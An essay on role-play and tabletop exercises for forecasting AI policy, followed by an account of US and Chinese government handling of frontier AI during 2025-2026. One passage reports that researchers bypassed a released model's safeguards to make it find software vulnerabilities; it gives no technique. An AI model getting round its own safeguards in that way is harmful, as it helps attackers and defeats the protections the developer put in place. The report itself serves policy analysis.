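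AI 2040's *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's recommended path for the United States, China and other countries, drew on tabletop exercises, conversations with experts at AI companies and the writers' own experience at OpenAI. In the plan, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. An American commitment to that delay would have to survive the presidential elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036. An exercise in which one player acts as president throughout can show whether one administration might accept the plan, but not whether its successors would keep to it.

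## Does assigning roles create the disagreement it appears to reveal?

Most of these exercises give each player a job, and many add a page on what the holder of that job wants. A sceptic could dismiss any dispute that follows with a short argument:

1. People treat a role sheet as an instruction to defend the interests described on it.
2. Designers write the sheets so that these interests clash.
3. A clash in the session is therefore evidence about the sheets, not about the government.

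If the commerce secretary's role sheet favours chip exports and the defense secretary's favours a ban, the simulation's designers have built in the disagreement. It may still be realistic, because the real departments might want exactly what the sheets describe. Experiments on assigned roles can test whether the roles produce disagreement, while research on role-play as a forecasting method bears on whether that disagreement matches what would happen in a real government.

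### How quickly a role changes what people believe

Cyert, March and Starbuck (1961), in *Two Experiments on Bias and Conflict in Organizational Estimation*, suspected that people who estimate costs or sales assume some mistakes will be punished more than others, even if nobody mentions a penalty. A cost analyst might expect more blame for an overrun than for a saving, and so guess high. Given the same numbers, people playing cost analysts and people playing sales analysts made clearly different forecasts. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, reports that a 1985 replication had similar results.

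*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 experiment in which the economist Linda Babcock and three colleagues varied when people learned their role. In the case, a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Two players read the same 27 pages of testimony, based on a real case in Texas, and guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a bonus for coming close. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and paid legal fees for every five minutes they failed to agree. Some pairs learned which side they were on before reading the testimony. Others learned only after making their guesses.

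Pairs who knew their roles from the start reached an impasse more often than pairs who learned them later. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found largely similar results. Knowing the role early seems to have caused impasses by changing how people interpreted the file. Autor notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis controlled for the gap between the two players' perceptions.

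Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, then used the same lawsuit to test whether they could remove the bias. They assigned roles to 49 pairs of business students before giving them the case file, and asked roughly half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Only 4 percent of the pairs asked to make the list failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others. Plaintiffs and defendants also differed less in what they expected the judge to award, with a gap of under $5,000 among pairs asked to make the list and almost $22,000 among the others, where plaintiffs expected the higher award. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponent but not in themselves.

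This is a large effect for a few sentences of instruction. The organisers of a cabinet exercise might turn a deadlock into an agreement by asking each secretary to write down the weakest points of their department's position. Readers therefore need the wording of the briefing to interpret a count of deadlocks. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that players may have taken cues from the experimenters, so some pairs might have settled because they took the instruction as a hint to do so.

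Players may come to believe the positions they are assigned, rather than only acting them out. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) studied 391 law students who held mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case. They worked in groups of three, with one student arguing for the government, one arguing for the defendant and one playing a justice. In an anonymous survey immediately after the roles had ended, more than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those who had argued for the defendant. The share among the justices was in between.

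Most of the students had been in their roles for 40 minutes or less. In two of the classes, Spamann reminded a random half of the students that they were now answering as neutral observers rather than advocates, and the reminder had no detectable effect. The bias might persist because people fit the evidence into a coherent story, which they don't necessarily lose when the role ends. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes earlier experiments in which people fit evidence into such stories.

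These experiments support a modified version of the sceptic's first premise. Players defend the interests they are assigned, and they also come to believe that the evidence favours their side. This complicates the debriefs at the end of AI exercises, because two hours of playing defense secretary may have changed the personal opinion that a player sincerely gives.

### What happens when the sheets are written to clash

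The second premise is true of some exercises. Avin and colleagues told players to pursue a world that matched their role's goals. They wanted conflict because they thought it would produce more creative ideas, and the scarcity of AI researchers in their game helped create it. This makes sense in a game meant to explore surprising futures, but it means some of the quarrels come from the design. RAND's committee exercises are less open to this objection because players could depart from their department's interests.

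Önkal, Sayım and Lawrence (2012), in *Wisdom of group forecasts*, compared groups given conflicting role sheets with groups given none. They divided 39 business students into 13 groups of three and asked each group to agree on sales forecasts for 20 products, starting from a computer's forecast. In seven groups, the students played the company's forecasting, marketing and production directors.

Each director read in their sheet that their post was superior to the others and that they deserved most of the credit for the company's success. The marketing director's sheet included a complaint about the production director's efforts to lower the forecasts, and the production director's included one about the marketing director's pride. The directors also received a script for each product. In one, the marketing director wanted a figure above the computer's forecast, the production director wanted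 one below it, and the forecasting director thought the computer's forecast was realistic.

After each group had agreed on a forecast, its three members privately recorded the figure they preferred. All three preferred the agreed figure for 78 percent of products in groups without roles, but for only 44 percent in groups with roles, where members often accepted forecasts they didn't prefer. The average of the three private figures differed from the agreed one by only 1.8 percent with roles and 0.4 percent without, and the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant. But opposing preferences can cancel out in an average, such as when marketing wants a higher figure and production wants a lower one.

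Groups with roles also left 33 percent of the computer's forecasts unchanged, compared with 8 percent for groups without roles, and made smaller changes on average. This resembles bureaucratic friction in a government, where two departments pull in opposite directions and the existing policy survives, but here the designers had told one director to push the forecasts up and another to push them down. The friction did no obvious harm, since the forecasts were about equally accurate with and without roles. The experiment was small, and because the role-players had scripts as well as job titles, it can't show how much they would have disagreed with titles alone.

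A role sheet can also cause conflict by what it tells a player about other people. Autor describes a 2003 experiment by Saul Kassin and two colleagues in which students playing detectives questioned suspects about a mock theft. The experimenters told some detectives that 80 percent of suspects were guilty and others that 20 percent were. Observers who heard only recordings of the interviews thought the suspects were more defensive when the detective expected guilt. They also judged 40 percent of those suspects guilty, compared with 30 percent of the others, though the statistical evidence for that difference is weak. Similarly, if the defense secretary's sheet describes the commerce secretary as a mouthpiece for industry, the defense secretary might provoke a defensive reply from the commerce secretary, even if the commerce secretary's own sheet is mild.

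### Do role-players reach the decisions that real organisations reach?

If the disagreement in role-play came only from assigning roles, role-play should predict real decisions poorly. Green tested its predictions on six past disputes that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a nurses' pay claim and a proposal for two companies to cooperate. Some people read about a dispute and chose the likeliest outcome from a list. Game theorists did the same, using whatever methods they liked. Other participants, mostly university students, took roles and argued until they reached a decision or ran out of time.

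Two of the cases each took place inside a single organisation. In one, which Green called Zenith, ten senior managers with conflicting interests had to decide whether their steel company should buy new plants. In the other, the directors of a drug company had a common purpose in a dispute over one of its products.

| Case | Correct by chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
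| Steel company's divided committee | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Drug company's united board | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Average of all six cases | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

The steel committee is the closest of the six to a divided cabinet. The real company bought two plants, but most of the game theorists predicted that it would buy none. Ten of the 17 role-playing groups chose correctly, and random choices among three options would do that well only about 3 percent of the time. Green gave the role of chairman to "natural leaders" in eight of the groups, but those groups were right only slightly more often (five of eight) than the others (five of nine). With the united board, the game theorists did at least as well as the role-players. This fits the earlier conclusion that treating an organisation as one player is safest when everyone in it would choose the same thing.

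These results count against the idea that role sheets alone determine what happens. The game theorists had all the sheets too, as did the people whose unaided judgements Green collected for the steel company. If the outcome had been obvious from the sheets, they should have been able to predict it. For *Role Thinking*, Green and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong later asked naval postgraduate students and second-year university students to think carefully about how each side would see a conflict, and collected 208 forecasts of nine conflicts. They reported that the naval students were right 31 percent of the time and the others 33 percent, when chance would give 28 percent. Groups that acted out the roles were right 60 percent of the time.

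Green also describes an exercise at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, in which executives played the managers of rival firms before a new market opened. The company ignored the exercise because the players didn't behave as the executives expected real competitors to. A manager later said it had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost". Anecdotes like this are easy to select, but this one suggests that behaviour in an exercise can be realistic even when experienced people find it implausible.

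The forecasting evidence has three limits. The studies share much of their data, since Green took the role-play results for four of his six cases from work summarised by Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*. Researchers chose most of the cases because people were already in conflict, so the cases provide little evidence of how often role-play would create a dispute in an organisation whose members agreed. Even when a role-play matches the real decision, the participants' arguments may not have been realistic.

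Research on group decisions also helps separate the effect of having several players from the effect of giving them different roles. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne, 2022) reports three large experiments on biases that can make foreign policy more aggressive, such as distrusting an offer because an adversary made it. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether the members decided as equals or one of them led. If a cabinet in an exercise behaves very differently from a single player, the explanation may therefore lie in the interests, information or rules that the designers gave its members.

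In the International Crisis War Game, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer had 580 players act as cabinet members of a country facing a nuclear crisis. The organisers varied what each cabinet knew about cyber weapons that could disable nuclear command systems. Comparing the cabinets can show how that information affected their plans, but not how the same players would have decided without cabinet posts.

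### What makes an exercise too quarrelsome or too calm

Caricatured roles exaggerate friction. If a commerce secretary's role sheet mentions only exports, the player has no reason to compromise on them. A real commerce secretary might also want the president's support for a new factory programme, and could give ground on exports to get it. Giving every player an equal say has a similar effect. Önkal and colleagues barred anyone from acting as the group's leader and required each group to agree on every forecast, so any of the three members could block agreement, whereas a president can overrule a divided cabinet.

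Adding seats also adds opportunities for conflict. Four players form 6 pairs, while ten form 45. If each pair has an independent 5 percent chance of a serious quarrel, the chance of at least one is 26 percent with four players and 90 percent with ten. A designer who gives ten departments a seat when only four would attend the real meeting could make a fairly cooperative government look divided.

Low stakes reduce conflict in an exercise. In the 1995 lawsuit experiment, a player who conceded $10,000 lost one dollar. Players in an AI exercise lose no money by conceding, and many would rather keep the afternoon friendly than win an argument about export controls. They also have no staff to question them for giving up part of their department's authority, and doing so doesn't put their careers at risk.

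Short sessions can hide delay. In the nurses' dispute, most of Green's groups finished in 45 minutes to an hour. He also ran two groups of people chosen for their relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither group had reached an agreement when he stopped them after an hour and a half. Two groups are too few to prove much, but experienced negotiators may have more objections to raise and be less willing to settle just because a session is ending.

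An exercise could exaggerate how much officials argue in a meeting and also miss the leaks, rewriting and lawsuits that follow it. These errors don't necessarily cancel out. If the exercise produces a loud argument followed by a quick decision, both the intensity of the argument and the speed of the decision could be misleading.

### Language models as players

Language models can fill every seat in an exercise cheaply, but early results suggested they were too agreeable. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared teams of national security experts with language models simulating such teams in a fictional US–China crisis, and found the simulated teams unrealistically harmonious.

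The software around a model can also remove friction. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a system built at In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. To simulate a team, the software prompts each member separately for a response, then has a designated leader combine the answers. Members can't reject the leader's version or stall until the next turn, so an objection from a simulated defense secretary affects the team's response only if the leader includes it.

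Hogan and Brennen also tested whether the models followed their assigned personalities. Two models played the leaders of fictional countries that both wanted the same province, and each leader was either a hawk or a dove. In 20 runs of each combination, armed conflict broke out once with two doves, four times with a dove and a hawk, and 14 times with two hawks. This was an improvement on an earlier study, which had found language models "inadequate at accounting for player backgrounds". But the doves were instructed to avoid war at all costs, while the hawks were allowed to start one. The models were largely following their instructions, as one would expect if the artifact argument is correct.

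*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes later work with Snow Globe, carried out jointly by In-Q-Tel and the CIA. In a trial with Mistral 7B, a small model, the researchers gave participants AI assistants based on a survey of what each person wanted. They were surprised by how similarly the assistants behaved. In other tests, the same model often favoured diplomatic negotiation even when this contradicted its assigned persona. GPT-3.5, a larger model, did this less often.

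For a game with six human players in April 2025, the team switched to the much larger GPT-4o and offered six deliberately contrasting assistants, including a Pacifist, an Aggressor, a Tactician and a Strategist. The assistants behaved distinctively. For example, the Aggressor gave a detailed list of military options when a player asked for them, and the Tactician steered a question about Ukraine towards the country's immediate role. They may have been more distinct because of the better model, the cruder personalities or both. If the personalities were the main cause, designers would have to trade subtlety for caricature to stop the characters from sounding alike.

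The assistants also advised people instead of bargaining with one another, so the game did not test whether simulated departments would obstruct each other's plans. Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4o and may keep to subtler roles. That would solve the excessive harmony, but a model that follows a role sheet perfectly will also reproduce any mistake in it.

Language models may be more useful as advisers to ministers than as ministers. Hogan and Brennen suggest giving a human player several AI assistants with different outlooks. A person playing the energy secretary could hear from a simulated lawyer and a simulated budget official before the cabinet meets, which would restore some of the internal advice that human exercises leave out. Models can also replay a game many times, so designers could change one sentence of a role sheet and see how often the result changes. This would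 measure the model's sensitivity to the wording, but people might react differently.

### Real officials are assigned roles too

Defenders of role-play can reply that governments assign roles too. An official who moves from the Treasury to the Pentagon starts reading different reports and answering to different people. If 40 minutes as an advocate can change a law student's sincere prediction, several years in a department could plausibly change an official's. Babcock and colleagues cite research suggesting that experienced trial lawyers and negotiators of teachers' contracts show a similar bias. When players read the same intelligence differently because of their roles, the exercise may have reproduced something that happens in real governments.

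Even a short session might be long enough for assigned roles to bias participants. Spamann's students were more divided in the classes that received their roles about half an hour before the argument than in the class that received them five days ahead. The classes also differed in other ways, including how much the students read, so this doesn't show that bias fades with time, but it does suggest that people can start seeing a case from their role's side without spending years in the job.

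The reply is a much weaker defence of what a particular role sheet contains. Önkal and colleagues could draw on field studies of forecasting committees, where marketing staff typically push for higher figures and production managers for lower ones. But designers of AI exercises often have to guess what a department would want in a situation that has never occurred. As the archival evidence on presidential advisers suggested, a sheet that gives secretaries different information is easier to justify than one that assigns them different policy preferences.

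Real officials also aren't assigned to departments at random. Spamann notes that studies of practising lawyers can't easily separate the effect of representing a client from the lawyers' earlier choice of which side to work for. People who choose defence careers may have cared about military strength before they started, so assigning roles at random could understate the differences between departments. But a president who appoints like-minded secretaries could produce a more united cabinet than random assignment would. In most of the nurses' dispute sessions, Green asked players whether they would sympathise more with a union or with management, then gave them roles to match.

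## How has the US government handled advanced AI in practice?

The US government's decisions about advanced AI between April 2025 and October 2026 show what several of its offices wanted and which of them could stop the others. Orders, court rulings and public statements document most of the outcomes. Accounts of who argued with whom come largely from unnamed officials, who may have taken sides.

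### Four days in charge of testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models and helps develop standards for them. In April 2026, the department chose Collin Burns to run it. Burns had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which was already in open conflict with the administration. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026).

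The Commerce Department gave a different account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It said Burns was still going through onboarding when the department itself decided on someone else, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. The two accounts agree about the result and the speed, but in the Post's account the White House overruled the department on a technical appointment.

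Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, took over as acting director, becoming CAISI's third head in about three months.

### An executive order, cancelled and then signed

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and said it would not release the model publicly. The White House then drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity under which developers could volunteer to let the government test their most capable models before release. CyberScoop described a draft that allowed up to 90 days for this testing.

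President Donald Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump said publicly that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and feared it would endanger America's lead over China.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts a more personal explanation from unnamed officials. David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March, called Trump that morning without telling the officials working on the order. He reportedly warned that voluntary reviews could turn into compulsory licensing. Fortune (2026) adds that, according to news reports, Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and indicated that he would not oppose it. Another source thought Trump just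 hated regulation, in which case the call may have mattered less. Like Robert Kennedy in 1962, Sacks had influence because the president listened to him, whatever his formal job.

Another faction close to Trump, reportedly including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, wanted him to sign the order. Days before the planned signing ceremony, the political strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies of Trump's movement had asked for a stronger measure, mandatory testing.

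On 2 June, 12 days after the cancellation, Trump signed an order that allowed up to 30 days of early access. A source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) that Sacks had secured the shorter window and kept the scheme voluntary when some officials wanted it mandatory. The same source said Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, had pushed for a clause ruling out compulsory licensing. But the draft leaked in May already had that clause, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to the leaked one. The shorter window is the clearest change the delay produced.

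That change affects both the testers' workload and the time they have for each model. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent period in which companies released six models in three months, or about one every 15 days. At that rate, if every developer took part, the government would have six models to test at any time under a 90-day review and two under a 30-day review, but the shorter review would give testers a third as long to study each one.

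### Who can test and who can decide

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also settled part of a dispute over which offices would run the reviews. It put three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The departments had 60 days to design the scheme and had to consult three other offices, including Commerce.

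The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". The order lists several officials for the director to consult about this, but none from the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. The order never names CAISI.

The office of the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, may have lost even more. Sources told The Daily Signal (*Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*) that the postponed order would have had Cairncross design the voluntary scheme. In the final text, his office is only consulted.

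Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap". The people who know most about testing frontier models often lack the power to decide anything, and the people with that power often can't test the models themselves. The gap is easiest to see office by office:

| Office | What it can test or assess | What it can decide |
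|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Frontier models, under voluntary agreements with five developers | Nothing about a model's release |
| NSA | Cyber capabilities and foreign threats, using classified information | Which models count as "covered" |
| Treasury | Has little background in AI | Helps design the reviews, and leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
| National nuclear security agency | Nuclear and radiological risks, in top-secret tests since 2024 | Nothing about a model's release |
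| Commerce secretary | Can draw on CAISI | Whether exporting a model requires a licence |

The NSA has considerable AI expertise as well as authority, so the gap is narrower for cyberattacks than for risks such as a model that escapes human control. Asia Society also says the arrangements were still changing quickly. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while departments implemented the order. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) cites sources who said that by October the voluntary reviews were running inside Commerce and had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If so, at least some of the work went back to the department with the testers, even though the order gave it a minor role.

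CAISI also had support in Congress. In a June letter, Senator Budd (2026) praised its research and sent copies to the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, the White House chief of staff and the director of the NSA. The recipients' offices probably all had a say in CAISI's future.

Under the order, developers can decline to take part, which gives them a veto that none of the consulted offices formally has. The government would need some other power to deal with an unwilling company, and it used one within ten days.

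### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Axios's *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Bessent, although the Treasury does not oversee AI testing.

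On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. His letter, described in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone.

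The order of 2 June did not prevent this. It states only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence, and it preserves the powers that departments already hold by law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the likely authority as a 2018 export control law, which lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs a licence. Commerce had often done so for shipments of chip technology to China, but it had never used the power this broadly.

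Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. Before then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, and promised the government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and computing power. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models could also identify the same vulnerabilities. The paper says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

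If CAISI thought the original safeguards were that strong, its experts and Lutnick, who had the authority to decide, reached different conclusions within the same department. But this is the company's summary of CAISI's view, and Lutnick may also have weighed things that CAISI's tests did not cover. Reuters also obtained the letter, and Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, relays its report that Lutnick cited possible use by Chinese and Russian military intelligence.

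Unnamed sources told Axios that the episode had worsened relations between departments. They said Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A White House spokesperson said on the record that the two were working closely together. Both accounts could be true, since officials can cooperate on a problem while competing for control of it.

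It is slightly unclear whether the restriction fully ended. Lutnick announced that neither model needed a licence any longer. Two weeks later, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the government still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the government to widen access to Mythos 5, so some form of approval may have continued without the formal rule.

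### The Department of War against Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the military began earlier. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account of the next few weeks. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

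Anthropic challenged the department in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August, a federal judge in California found that the department had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington, DC voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other power, so the department could keep removing Claude from its systems despite losing in California. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing work the department considered authorised. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Anthropic said it was considering further review.

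Other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's technology during the same dispute. On 17 April, Amodei met administration officials who were seeking wider access to Mythos, and the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Six days later, according to the Washington Post's sources, the White House removed Burns for having worked at Anthropic. Mitchell cites an Axios report that the NSA was already using an early version of Mythos, although the NSA is part of the department that was removing Anthropic's products.

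A unitary actor could have done some of this. A single buyer that wants a product on its own terms might threaten the supplier one week and negotiate the next, and a security agency might need an exception to a general ban. The two designations also show that one department could carry out a consistent policy quickly. But reports that Bessent was more reasonable and Hegseth was openly hostile fit a divided government better than a deliberate strategy. Those reports again rely on unnamed sources, apart from Hegseth's public criticism of the company.

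### Nvidia's chips for China

Commerce changed its policy on AI chips in a similar way. On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it would need a licence to sell China its H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. On 14 July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had assured the company it would get the licences. Lutnick publicly linked the reversal to a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets.

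Opponents of the sales objected but could not stop them. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in protest. Twenty security specialists and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, also wrote to him in protest. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the Chinese sales. The Senate later passed a measure giving American buyers priority for advanced chips, but negotiators left it out of the final defence bill. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200, for a 25 percent share.

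Nvidia wanted access to the market, its critics in Congress and the security world wanted to preserve America's lead in computing power, and Lutnick defended the sales as part of a wider trade bargain. The president could approve the sales without a vote in Congress, which could have stopped him only by passing a law, probably over his veto. In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that members of Congress were still seeking tough new limits.

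### Quick decisions and frequent reversals

Most of these decisions took much less time than the five-office example would suggest:

| Decision | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the head of CAISI | Burns starts work, by the Post's account | Burns leaves | 3 |
| Sign the AI order | Trump cancels the ceremony | Trump signs | 12 |
| Restrict Fable 5 | Anthropic releases the model | Lutnick sends the letter | 3 |
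| Lift the restriction | Lutnick sends the letter | Lutnick withdraws the controls | 18 |
| Exclude Claude from military systems | Hegseth sets a deadline | Hegseth declares a supply chain risk | 7 |
| Review that exclusion in Washington, DC | Hegseth declares a supply chain risk | The appeals court rules | 206 |
| Reopen H20 sales | The government requires a licence | Nvidia reports the government's assurance | 96 |

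These numbers depend on when the count starts. Officials had worked on the AI order for weeks before Trump cancelled the ceremony, and the order came 56 days after the Mythos announcement that prompted it. That is still fast for a policy involving at least six offices. The cases also made the news partly because they were dramatic, whereas proposals quietly dropped during review leave no dates to count.

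The speed of these decisions supports Krasner's objection to Allison. Trump could stop an order that his officials had prepared, and one cabinet secretary could withdraw a commercial model worldwide in an evening. A court took by far the longest to decide, and no president or secretary could hurry it.

But in four of these cases, the government reversed itself. It chose a head for CAISI and then replaced him, scheduled an order and then postponed it, restricted Fable 5 and then released it, and blocked the H20 and then allowed it. Objections cause delay before anyone acts when a decision needs five approvals, but if one person can act alone, they may only be heard at the last minute, as Sacks's apparently were, or after the decision has taken effect.

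Reversals can also happen without friction. A unitary actor would lift a restriction once a company had fixed the problem and made useful promises, which is roughly Anthropic's account of Fable 5, and it might reopen chip sales in exchange for magnets. The cancelled order is better evidence of internal conflict, because the threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks changed little between the invitations and the phone call.

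All these cases raise the question of who should decide whether a powerful model is safe to release, and delay is easier to find in the government's efforts to answer it. Frazier and Rozenshtein complained in May that the administration had no reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI. By October, Trump had appointed a task force to create such a process.

### The Super Intelligence Force

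Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Department of War. The vice president, Hegseth, Bessent and Sacks are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Trump did not say what powers the force would have.

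Curi describes the task force's job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". According to Curi, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Kupor said on the record that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" about the need to win. Officials could still disagree deeply about how to win, and Kupor acknowledged that people in Washington have different views. He suggested that the task force might divide AI regulation among several agencies, which could leave the gap between expertise and authority largely unchanged.

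The task force has 120 days to report. If the period began with Trump's announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts from 15 October, when the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. That would move the deadline to 12 February.

That first meeting led to a request for another report, in which the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology will assess the risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Sacks became a co-chair of that council in March, so one side of the dispute may have unusual influence over the evidence the task force considers.

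The members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They did divide some of the work. Michael will build a system for companies to report security breaches and other incidents, while Clayton and Cairncross will oversee a voluntary accord that AI chief executives signed in September. The leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports. Michael, a sceptic of regulation, will therefore design one of the government's main sources of information about whether more regulation is needed.

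### What Congress could change

Congress did not vote on any of the decisions in the table, but laws it had passed earlier made several of them possible. Lutnick's letter probably relied on the 2018 export control law, and the appeals court upheld Hegseth's designation under a procurement security law from the same year. Members of Congress who object to how a president uses such powers can hold hearings, withhold money or write narrower laws, but these take much longer than issuing a letter or a designation.

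The midterm elections of November 2026 came after all of these decisions, so they could have influenced the decisions only through officials' expectations. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggested in May that falling poll numbers might push Trump towards the populists who wanted mandatory testing. The new Congress first meets in January 2027, about a month before the task force's deadline. It will be able to question the task force's leaders about the report, set CAISI's funding, and decide whether to put any part of the voluntary system into law. Unlike an executive order, which any president can change, a law would also bind Trump's successor.

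## How divided is China's government on AI, and what does that mean for talks with Washington?

Scholars of Chinese politics have long argued that even China, whose leaders face no competitive elections and no courts that could stop them, does not fit a model with one player per state. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg followed energy decisions, including the plan for the Three Gorges dam, through the bureaucracy. They found ministries and provinces bargaining with one another at almost every stage. Political scientists call this pattern fragmented authoritarianism.

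A Chinese government body cannot give binding orders to another body of the same rank, and a province ranks as high as a ministry. A project that involves several bodies of equal rank therefore needs either their consent or a superior with time to overrule them. The party can appoint every official involved and still wait years for an answer. These bodies are much like the five offices with vetoes in the earlier example, except that a superior can step in at any point and end the wait.

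### Who controls what

At least nine bodies or groups of bodies have a part in Chinese AI policy, according to Asia Society:

| Body | Its part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content, algorithms and data security, and clears generative AI services for public use |
| Industry ministry | Makes industrial policy and technical standards |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans investment and infrastructure, including data centres |
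| Science ministry | Funds research and sets innovation strategy |
| Foreign ministry | Represents China in international AI talks, with little technical capacity of its own |
| Commerce ministry | Runs export controls and trade tools |
| Public security and state security ministries | Handle cybercrime, network security and intelligence |
| People's Liberation Army | Tracks commercial breakthroughs for military use |
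| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Links expert institutions, several of which test models, but has no official power |

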